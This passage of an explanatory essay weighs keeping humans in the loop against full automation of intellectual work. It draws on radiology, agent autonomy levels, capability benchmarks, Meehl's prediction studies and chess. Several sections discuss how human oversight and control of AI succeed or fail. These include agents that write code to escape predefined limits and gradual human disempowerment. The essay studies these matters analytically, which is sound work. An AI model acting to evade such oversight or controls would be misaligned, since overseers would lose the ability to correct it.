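# Should a Human Stay in the Loop for Intellectual Work? Human Oversight and the Limits of Full Automation

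## What it means to keep a human in the loop

An automated system has a "human in the loop" when it cannot act on a case until a person has approved or decided it. The phrase is older than today's artificial intelligence, but people now use it mostly about AI, and mostly to reassure others that somebody will check a diagnosis, contract or program drafted by software before it counts. People disagree about whether that check is worth having, because AI systems now do some of this work better than the people assigned to check them.

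The dispute concerns intellectual tasks, which produce a judgement, a text, a design, a program, a proof or a plan. Deciding where a warehouse should go is an intellectual task, unlike driving a forklift, which is physical work. An intellectual task is fully automated when software does the whole task and no person reviews the individual case. It still counts as fully automated if people built the system, chose where it runs and checked last month's results, but nobody looks at this patient's scan or this applicant's file.

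### In, on and over the loop

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads head scans. Emergency doctors order these scans to find out quickly whether a patient is bleeding inside the skull. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool of this kind as its worked example. The tool marks suspect regions on the scan and gives the probability of a bleed. The hospital can involve a radiologist in using it in several ways.

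With the radiologist in the loop, the software drafts a finding but sends nothing out until the radiologist has reviewed it, even if the radiologist is busy. The radiologist opens the case, sees the scan, the marked region, the probability and the draft, and then signs, edits or rejects the draft.

With the radiologist on the loop, the software sends its finding straight to the emergency department and pages the surgeons if it detects blood. The radiologist watches the list of cases as they go through, and can open any of them and stop or overwrite a report. If the radiologist is busy, everything still goes out. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the loop vocabulary, gives the usual meaning of "on the loop" as a person who could intervene but does not have to. How useful the intervention is depends on timing, since overwriting a report does little once a surgeon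 has acted on it.

People over the loop don't normally see individual scans. A senior radiologist and a safety officer decide whose scans the software may read and how high the probability must be before it raises an alarm. They review the results in bulk to check, for example, whether misses rose after the hospital changed scanners. They can change the threshold, have the software retrained or switch it off, but they can't help the patient who is being scanned at the time.

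These labels overlap with full automation. With a human over the loop, every case is fully automated, and people govern the system that handles them. With a human on the loop, only some cases are reviewed, as when a radiologist opens one scan while forty others scroll past. A hospital can therefore truthfully say that it has a human on the loop even when nearly all of its scans go out without a person reading them.

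### Assistance and oversight

Technology executives use the phrase even more loosely. The Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* sorts their uses into three: the AI helps a person who is working, the AI hands control to a person at key moments, or a person reviews the AI's finished work. Its example of the second is Operator, an early agent from OpenAI (an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little direction). Operator booked restaurants and bought concert tickets, and stopped to let the user type in passwords and payment details.

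The first and last of these uses describe different jobs. In assistance, a person does the task and the AI helps. For example, a radiologist reads every slice of a scan and writes the finding, while the software points out places to look at again. In oversight, the AI does the task and a person checks it. Wilson and colleagues find the same division in decades of engineering literature, where the machine helps the human in some designs and the human helps the machine in others.

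The question of whether to keep the person really starts with oversight. Under assistance there is no finding without the radiologist, so nobody needs to ask what the radiologist is for. Under oversight the finding exists before the radiologist sits down. As far as the patient's result is concerned, everything the radiologist adds lies in the cases where the signed report differs from the draft. Those changes may be improvements or mistakes, or there may be hardly any of them, and the review costs time in every case. (A person may also be there to answer for the result, which is a separate reason and partly a matter of law.)

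In practice, assistance and oversight are hard to separate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user of an AI agent holds both roles at once, wanting a job done and having to judge whether each step is safe. A person's role can also change gradually. A radiologist who begins by reading every slice and after some months looks only at the marked regions has moved from assistance to oversight, even though the software and the job description have not changed.

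### Where the phrase comes from

Mitchell and colleagues identify three lineages behind the phrase "human in the loop." The person had a different job in each, which explains part of the confusion about what the phrase means.

In aviation and process control, the loop was a physical circuit. A sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with a target, an actuator moves something, and the sensor takes a new reading. The engineer Thomas Sheridan drew an extended version in which a person monitors the controller and can operate or reprogram it, to prevent harm when the automatic part goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues think this may be one of the earliest such drawings. They object that decision-making software has no such circuit, because its information comes from many places and its decisions do not routinely feed back to those sources. The objection has some practical force, since a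 radiologist who signs a report may never learn whether it was right, while a pilot who corrects an autopilot sees the aircraft respond within seconds.

The same engineering tradition produced finer distinctions than in, on and over the loop. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model with a ten-level scale of automation. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it decides and acts while ignoring the person. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. This is roughly the difference between a human in the loop and a human on it. The model also let a designer set the level separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The scale is now mainly of historical interest, but the model's separation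 of informing from deciding remains useful.

The idea of authorisation comes from weapons. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report by Bonnie Docherty sorted weapons by the human's role: in the loop if a human must order the use of force, on the loop if a human can abort it, and out of the loop if no human has a part in it. The standard argument against requiring a human order is that it takes too long. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in remarks quoted by Axios that he had never heard anyone propose that AI should decide on a nuclear launch, or object to AI intercepting missiles when seconds count. He placed the hard cases in between, such as when a bomber is approaching and there is no time to ask a human.

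In machine learning, the human in the loop is a teacher. People label images, score answers and correct outputs, and developers train the next version of the system on the results. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a real loop but note that nobody designed it to provide oversight. A radiologist's correction may help next year's patients through retraining, but it helps the current patient only if it arrives before anyone acts on the report. A radiologist who is teaching the system should also see different scans from one who is guarding against its errors, with the most informative going to the first and the most dangerous to the second.

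### What oversight has to achieve

Defining human oversight by its purpose avoids some of this. Gaube and colleagues published a working definition that came out of a 2025 meeting of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. They define human oversight as deliberate work to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms from the system less likely and less severe.

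The definition excludes much that is called oversight. "Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned the role, trained the person for it and given it a place in the organisation, so a nurse who happens to notice an odd report does not count. Intervention requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. A night clerk who can cancel a report but cannot read a scan lacks the understanding, and a radiologist who receives a copy after the operation lacks the power.

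Gaube and colleagues then describe three standards of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last.

The lowest level is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence. For example, if a patient moves during a scan and the software reports that it cannot read the images, a radiologist reads them instead. The radiologist must know enough about the case to take over safely, but does not have to discover that the software has failed.

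Detecting errors is harder because nothing flags them. Suppose the software reports with high confidence that a brain scan shows no bleeding, but there is a thin line of blood along the edge of the brain. The radiologist has to doubt a report that looks just like the correct ones, then decide whether to override it. Oversight succeeds only if the error is visible, the person reviewing it can see it, and the available intervention works.

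Synergy, the highest standard, requires the person and the system together to do better than either would alone. To meet it, the person must override wrong outputs without overriding too many right ones, so the standard counts the harm overseers do as well as the harm they prevent.

### Augmentation and synergy

People discussing AI at work often confuse augmentation with synergy. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy is a stronger condition, in which a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. The invented scores below, for the percentage of head scans read correctly at four hospitals, show how the two can differ.

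| Hospital | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Radiologist with AI | Augmentation? | Synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 90 | 94 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 84 | 90 | 87 | Yes | No |
| C | 84 | 90 | 82 | No | No |
| D | 90 | 84 | 92 | Yes | Yes |

Hospital B does three points better than it did under its old practice but three points worse than the software would do alone, so it has augmentation without synergy. At hospital D, the radiologist is a better reader than the AI, so any augmentation is also synergy. Augmentation can occur without synergy only when the AI is the stronger of the two, so the distinction matters more as the software improves.

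Where a person has the final say over an AI's answers, the arithmetic is simple:

team score = AI score + (errors the person corrects − correct answers the person spoils) ÷ number of cases

Suppose the software at hospital B reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The radiologist corrects 40 of the wrong ones but also overturns 70 of the right ones, which leaves 870 right. Any of the 40 corrections would make a persuasive example of the value of human review, yet the hospital would have had better results without it. At hospital A, the radiologist corrects 60 and spoils 20, so review helps. Which hospital is more typical is an empirical question, though Wilson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of over a hundred studies in which humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone.

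A single score also doesn't show which kinds of error changed. A missed bleed can kill, while a false alarm usually leads to a second look, so hospital B might reasonably keep its radiologist if the 40 corrections mostly fixed misses and the 70 spoiled answers were mostly false alarms.

The word "augmentation" is also used more loosely. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that use of the company's AI leaned toward augmentation (57%) over automation (43%). Those figures describe how people work with the software and don't measure whether they do the work any better.

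### What AI can do by itself in December 2026

How often the AI is stronger than the human depends on the task, and the figures go out of date within months. One widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a large set of mostly software tasks and gives models the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. The headline figure uses a reliability of 50%.

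When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times contain a systematic error, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

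A 50% horizon is also far from enough to justify leaving a model unsupervised. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half the tasks of that length, and someone has to find out which ones. That is easier when a test can check the result, and models have progressed fastest on tasks of that kind. METR also included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

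The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report, puts the median project at 11.5 hours of professional work. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. Some of that rise came from the set-up around the model, in which a second AI agent played a demanding client and sent poor work back. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, and both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

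The leading model delivers acceptable work on two in five projects without human help. Results were less favourable when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Consistency is another problem, and possibly the more important one for unsupervised use. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped in families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The paper uses those runs to estimate how often a single answer is right, and how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The five best models gave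 a correct single answer 96% to 98% of the time but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter measure. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% on single answers and 73.7% on the stricter measure.

Some drop is inevitable, because even a model with an independent 99% chance of being right on each try would get all sixteen right only about 85% of the time. Human raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. That figure should be compared with the models' single-answer scores, because the raters were not given sixteen tries. The comparison is still skewed on both sides, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four raters had solved and that some model had already got wrong.

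The pattern of errors is more relevant to oversight. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. This is encouraging for synergy, because a reviewer can add most where the AI makes mistakes that a person would not. Less encouragingly, when one of the top twelve models failed in a family of four variants, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. If a scan-reading system made errors scattered like that, the radiologist could not learn which kinds of scan to distrust and would have to keep reading all of them.

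## The case for keeping a person in charge of each important judgement

If software that reads scans makes scattered errors, somebody has to read every scan to catch them, and many doctors think hospitals should pay for that. On this view, a person should make or approve every judgement that could seriously hurt someone. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), said "physicians have to be in the loop." He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room.

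People defend this position with two kinds of argument. The instrumental argument is that keeping a person in charge produces better results, such as fewer missed bleeds or wrongful denials. The non-instrumental argument is that a person should make some judgements even if a machine would get more of them right. Evidence about accuracy can refute the instrumental argument, but it can only show how much accuracy would be lost by following the non-instrumental one.

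### What the medical associations ask for

At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA adopted policies that accept AI as an assistive tool but reject it as an autonomous decision-maker. The most concrete policy concerns health insurers, which use software to help decide whether to pay for a treatment. The AMA opposes letting autonomous or even semi-autonomous systems replace a doctor's review of those decisions. It also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind each refusal, and it wants audits whenever the model or the guidelines change significantly. Because an insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, a qualified reviewer protects the patient both from software errors and from refusals the insurer may have intended the system to make.

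The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework published in August, is more flexible about who does what. Its stated aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today." It lists five lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgement and training future doctors, and predicts that patients will still need doctors for the "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. A hospital could follow the framework and still let software read some scans without review, because it leaves doctors to help decide where human oversight remains essential.

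The American College of Physicians (ACP), which has 163,000 members in internal medicine and related fields, takes a similar line. The ACP (2024) recommended that AI enhance human intelligence, not replace it. In a later ethics paper, the ACP (2026) asked doctors to use AI in ways that preserve their own judgement. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the paper's three guideposts are relationality, self-governance and competence. Competence is an instrumental concern. Self-governance is partly instrumental too, since the ACP wants hospitals to check AI tools locally while federal review is still limited. Relationality, the bond between doctor and patient, is harder to classify. A trusted doctor may get better results because patients say more and follow advice, but many patients also value being cared for by a person, whatever the results.

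These policy statements come from organisations whose members earn their living from the work in question. They may still be right, but they are poor evidence on whether a doctor's review improves results. A JAMA opinion piece published the day before the August framework argued that such review will soon make results worse. The AMA's own position seems mixed. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, reports on a later AMA framework for AI agents whose central demand is in that title. The demand implies that AI could one day have clinical authority, but the AMA's article *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* offers no similar route to a licence.

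### What a person might catch

The simplest instrumental argument is that the person knows something the system doesn't. Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, gives an example in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*. More than once, the scans, coma score and other data indicated no change in a patient's condition, but Ackerson felt that something was off and acted on that feeling. Ackerson believes that deferring to the data would have changed the outcome each time.

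Stories like this are common among clinicians, but they cover only the times the clinician was right. Nobody counted the times a similar feeling led to a needless scan or drug. Giving the system more information may also solve the problem. If Ackerson was reacting to a change in a patient's breathing or colour, a camera might detect it too.

A person may also stop one error from spreading. Suppose every reader, human or software, misses one bleed in 50. If a patient with a bleed gets a second opinion from a radiologist with unrelated blind spots, the chance that both readers miss it is one in 2,500. If the second opinion comes from another hospital running the same software, it repeats the first and the chance stays at one in 50. Real radiologists find many of the same scans difficult, so the true advantage is smaller, and it disappears if the radiologist tends to accept whatever the software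 drafted. However, once somebody has found a shared error, a single update can fix it everywhere.

The hardest argument to answer concerns failures that nobody thought to test for. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI agents in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, ranking agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's text. At successively higher levels, the model chooses which part of the program runs, which tools to use and how, and what to do next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Below that level, developers decide in advance which functions exist, so they can, for instance, block an agent from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code can create a function that nobody thought to block.

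The paper argues that the risk to people grows as they give up more control. Errors accumulate over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Actions that are safe individually can also do harm in combination. The paper cites a night in 1980 when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people averted war only by comparing several warning systems and finding that the alarm was false.

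The example supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Those people had a second, independent source of information and an overwhelming reason to use it, while a radiologist with forty drafts to sign may have neither. The rest of the paper's evidence is conceptual. Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research, industry surveys and news, sorted the claimed benefits and harms under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and reasoned about how each would change with autonomy, but they did not measure any harms. They also found that some benefits, such as efficiency, can grow with autonomy, so their conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" holds only if agents just below full autonomy can deliver nearly all of those benefits.

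Their proposal also doesn't require a person to approve each case. A scan reader that sends out its own reports is fully automated, yet it sits low on their scale because it cannot write code. They ask for firm boundaries, reliable override systems and people who can say no. Coding agents are a harder case because many now write and run their own code, usually inside a restricted environment. Whether the proposal rules them out depends on what "fully autonomous" means. The paper's table of levels suggests it means writing and running code at all, but the text limits it to doing so "beyond predefined constraints."

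### Tools built for experts

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), David Autor, an economist at MIT, and James Manyika, an executive at Google, want to keep experts involved, but in a better role than checking AI's work. They distinguish automation tools, such as lifts and automatic gearboxes, which do a job without their user's expertise, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chainsaws, which are useful only to someone with the relevant expertise. Collaboration tools only have to make their users better, so they can be less reliable than automation tools, which have to work almost every time.

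A tool built to replace an expert causes trouble when it isn't quite good enough to do so, because the expert stays on as a fail-safe with little practice and little idea of what the machine was doing. Autor and Manyika's main example is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in June 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disengaged, as designed. The pilots had little recent experience of flying by hand and faced at least nineteen warning and caution messages. They stalled a flyable aircraft and never recovered.

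Unlike an autopilot, a head-up display doesn't fly the plane. It is a transparent screen that shows the aircraft's path, pitch and speed in the pilot's line of sight. If it fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls, so there is no sudden handover. Airlines have found that landings with these displays cause fewer tail strikes and burst tyres than automatic landings do.

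Autor and Manyika think some medical AI has the same flaw as the autopilot. In one study, seeing predictions from a tool called CheXpert did not make radiologists more accurate on average, though the tool alone outperformed two-thirds of them. CheXpert could not use the patient's history or discuss a disagreement, so the radiologist could only accept its answer or overrule it. Autor and Manyika contrast this with a study of 2,133 difficult cases, in which doctors who reviewed AI suggestions got 15 to 20 percent more cases right than AI alone. They attribute the different results to design.

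Autor and Manyika argue for tools that assist people, and their argument counts against a good deal of human oversight. A radiologist who approves finished drafts all day is more like the crew of Flight 447, who were monitoring an autopilot, than like a pilot who flies the plane with a head-up display. Citing Autor and Manyika in favour of a mandatory signature therefore misreads their argument.

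Their case also weakens as AI improves, as they partly concede. They expect AI to take on some diagnostic tasks by itself and allow that it "may indeed do better over time" alone. In August 2025 they thought AI would not be ready to replace experts outright for most of the next decade. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores since then makes that forecast look too slow for some kinds of work, although a tool that still fails on more than half its projects can hardly be left to work alone. Their argument holds longest for what they call expert decisions, which are high-stakes, one-off choices such as how to treat a particular cancer patient. Nobody may ever learn the right answer in these cases, so it is hard to show that a machine is more reliable.

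### Judges who could be judged

Two American law professors, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, expect the argument that humans are needed to catch machines' errors to weaken as machines improve. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they give a reason for human judgement that would hold even if a machine were more accurate. They argue from democratic equality that people who judge others should be liable to be judged by others in turn.

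Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main case is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could be on trial next year. The juror decides with that in mind, and the verdict is a community's judgement of one of its own members. Software has no such stake, since nobody can imprison it or take away its children. They conclude that courts will not be ready for robot jurors until robots can also be defendants.

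This argument would hold even if a juror's sense of shared vulnerability made verdicts less accurate. But it does require the person to make the decision, and a judge who takes a defendant's sentence straight from a risk score has left that decision to the machine. The argument also applies to fewer decisions than its supporters sometimes want. It doesn't cover a radiologist looking for blood on a scan, for example, because the radiologist is not passing judgement on the patient.

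Existing courts do not fit the requirement of role reversal well. A judge who rules on asylum claims is usually a citizen who will never need asylum from that country, and a well-paid official who cuts off somebody's benefits is unlikely ever to claim them. The requirement does little to constrain anyone if reversal only has to be possible in principle, but if reversal has to be realistic, many human decisions fail it along with the automated ones.

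Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, replies more broadly in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). The paper considers four possible grounds for such a right: greater accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about that individual, and harmful side effects on others. Huq finds that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision, and proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. Calibration means that predictions match what happens. For example, if a bail system gives a group of defendants a 30% risk of missing court, about 30% of them should miss it. A defendant could challenge a system that fails this test, but usually has no comparable way to challenge a judge's hunch.

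Huq's proposal answers people who want a human to decide because they fear machine errors. It doesn't refute the argument for role reversal in criminal trials, because calibration concerns how often the machine is right, while Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask who is entitled to judge. But following their principle could mean accepting more wrong verdicts. If a court's software reached the wrong verdict in 2% of cases and its juries in 5%, keeping the juries would mean 30 extra wrong verdicts per thousand trials, some of them convictions of innocent people. A supporter of role reversal has to say how many such verdicts to accept for the sake of equality, and the argument includes no such number.

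A related worry is the responsibility gap, where harm occurs but no person had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed for it. Whether such a gap arises depends largely on how the law assigns liability.

### Work whose purpose is understanding

For some intellectual work, people want more than a correct answer. The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when they help people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics," and that counting theorems doesn't measure this. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a massive computer calculation, many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought few of them doubted the result. They wanted to understand why it was true, and the calculation didn't help them do that.

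Early in his career, the topologist Thurston quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field, and graduate students stopped entering it. Many interesting questions remained, but Thurston's papers were hard for outsiders to follow. People also wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems, and a stream of finished results didn't give them that. If one mathematician could drive people away from a field this way, AI systems that settle famous problems could do the same in many fields at once.

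Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked Thurston's essay, were not persuaded. Their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* says that Thurston was describing the understanding a teacher might want to give students. They thought his essay had distracted from the need to label honestly what has and hasn't been proved, and to have a proof in the written record. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) adds that people who quote Thurston tend to forget this quarrel. Jaffe and Quinn had used his work on geometrisation as an example of speculative mathematics, so his essay was partly a defence of the way he worked.

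Jaffe and Quinn objected to a mathematician who had the insight but had not written out all the details. An AI proof with a formal version does the reverse, supplying every detail, perhaps before any person has the insight. Thurston wrote that formal proofs were "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being. They are now within reach, and the remaining dispute is whether they are enough.

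Not all mathematicians writing in 2026, after AI had proved several famous open problems, shared Thurston's priorities. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) cites his essay with admiration for its account of how mathematicians often feel that a statement is true long before they can prove it. It asks how to make this kind of intuition, or "proof by vibe", reliable. Because that question is about correctness, a program that checks every step of a proof goes a long way towards answering it, but such a program would leave Thurston's question open.

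Thurston's argument gives people a role other than reviewer. If understanding is the aim, somebody has to study the proof, explain it and find other uses for its ideas. This work can come after the theorem is accepted as proved, and AI may help by explaining its own proofs. The argument also doesn't extend to all intellectual work. A patient being scanned for a bleed wants it found quickly, and would gain little from a radiologist who understood the finding but reached it an hour later.

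### Institutions that need people's work

The broadest argument concerns the combined effect of millions of individual decisions to remove people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. People maintain this partly through deliberate actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they cannot run without them. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep those workers healthy, educated and reasonably content.

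AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people without any system rebelling or any sudden jump in ability. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI takes over most of the work, wages shrink, and people lose much of their power as consumers along with their power to strike. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing the rules. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose the ability to affect what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

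*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, identifies their shared assumption that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because AI depends on chip factories, power stations and political order, and a population that was losing its income could disrupt all of them long before it became powerless. People may also keep their influence by owning the machines or taxing them. Norway has remained democratic while earning much of its public revenue from oil, although it built its democratic institutions first, and other oil states have done much worse.

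If Kulveit and colleagues are right, requiring a reviewer's signature does little to protect people's influence. In their account, people have influence because institutions need their work. A hospital that employs a radiologist only because the law requires a signature doesn't need the radiologist's work, and would save money if the law changed. While the law lasts, radiologists have some leverage because they could refuse to sign. But Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to firms that don't, and those competitors would have good reason to lobby against the requirement.

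### What better machines would change

More reliable machines would weaken the instrumental arguments at different rates. The argument from missing knowledge fails once the system has the information the person was using, which could happen quickly in a hospital that records everything. The argument from repeated errors weakens as errors become rarer, but a system that is wrong once in 100,000 cases can still be wrong about the same rare disease in every hospital that uses it. The argument from unforeseen failures will last longest, because a good test record is evidence only about conditions like those in the test, and an agent that can do more things has more ways to fail outside them. But keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can catch such failures, and a better machine may make that harder by giving reviewers fewer errors to practise on.

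Autor and Manyika's argument would no longer hold for any task where the machine became dependable enough to need no fail-safe, as lifts did, but it would still hold where nobody can say which answer was right. Dependable machines would remove most of the doctors' associations' case for having doctors review scans, but less of their case for keeping the doctor who talks to the patient.

The role reversal argument and the claim that people should understand mathematics would both still hold if machines were perfectly accurate, because neither depends on machines making mistakes. But acting on them would mean giving up more accuracy or speed as the gap between machines and people widened. The gradual disempowerment argument would grow stronger, since reliable machines are the ones that institutions could use to do without people.

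## The case for removing the person where the machine is better

Some doctors and technologists think institutions should remove people from decisions wherever a machine gets more cases right. They argue that a person who can overrule a more accurate machine will mostly make the results worse. Psychologists were debating this decades before language models existed.

### Formulas against clinicians

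In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making a prediction from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in every one, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

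In one early study, college counsellors and an equation each predicted freshmen's grades. The equation used an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, plus more test scores, an eight-page personal record and an interview with the student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

By 1996 William Grove had collected 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula clearly won in 64, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the clinicians clearly won in eight. (A clear win meant a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.) The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and experienced clinicians did little or no better against the formula than novices. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the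 full report by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. It covers the same collection of studies, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an assessment of Meehl's work, judged that his early conclusion had held up well.

Many clinicians replied that there was nothing to argue about because they used both methods, but Grove and Meehl argued that they still had to choose which one to follow when the two conflicted. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant. A hospital faces the same choice when a radiologist disagrees with the software.

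Meehl did allow an exception, now known as the broken leg. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor's doctor knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula takes no account of broken legs, so the doctor should overrule it. Overruling is justified here because the fact is rare, easy to verify and almost decisive. But people think they have found such exceptions far more often than they really have. Jolene Ackerson's feeling that something was wrong with a patient may have come from a fact of this kind or from unease alone.

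Meehl's evidence supports removing the person from only part of the work. One formula combined 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It predicted better than psychiatrists who weighed the evidence in their heads. The psychiatrists were useful observers, but the formula was better at combining what they saw. Language models are also less consistent than formulas. A regression equation always gives the same answer to the same inputs, whereas the leading models in *Humanity's First Exam* did markedly worse when they had to be right on every attempt.

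### What happened in chess

Chess players have tested teams of people and machines for nearly thirty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

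In 2005 a website held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. The winners were two American amateurs using three computers. Kasparov thought their skill at directing their computers' analysis made up for knowing less about chess than the grandmasters did.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern dates the end of that advantage to around 2007, when people began losing games through mistakes that the opposing engine could exploit, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. People increasingly left the play to the engine and spent their time preparing openings. In a 2017 tournament an engine playing alone came first, and the best team with a human in it came third.

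In correspondence chess, players have days to consider each move and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards describes beating the Russian correspondence champion in 2017 with a move that engines had overlooked because it seemed at first to lose a piece. After engines based on neural networks arrived, Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. A post in the lichess forum thread *ELO rating* reports that the next championship produced 126 draws and no wins.

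Those draws show that people can no longer beat each other when both have strong engines, but not that the people made their engines play worse, because well-played chess may end in a draw anyway. Some players think people still contribute. In a LessWrong discussion, *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player describes looking for errors in opening books and luring opponents into them, but adds that human help takes a lot of time.

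Chess also suits machines unusually well. Both players see the whole board, so neither can know a relevant fact about the position that the engine lacks, and the result shows clearly who played better. Doctors seldom have such complete information or such clear feedback.

### The argument for autonomous medical AI

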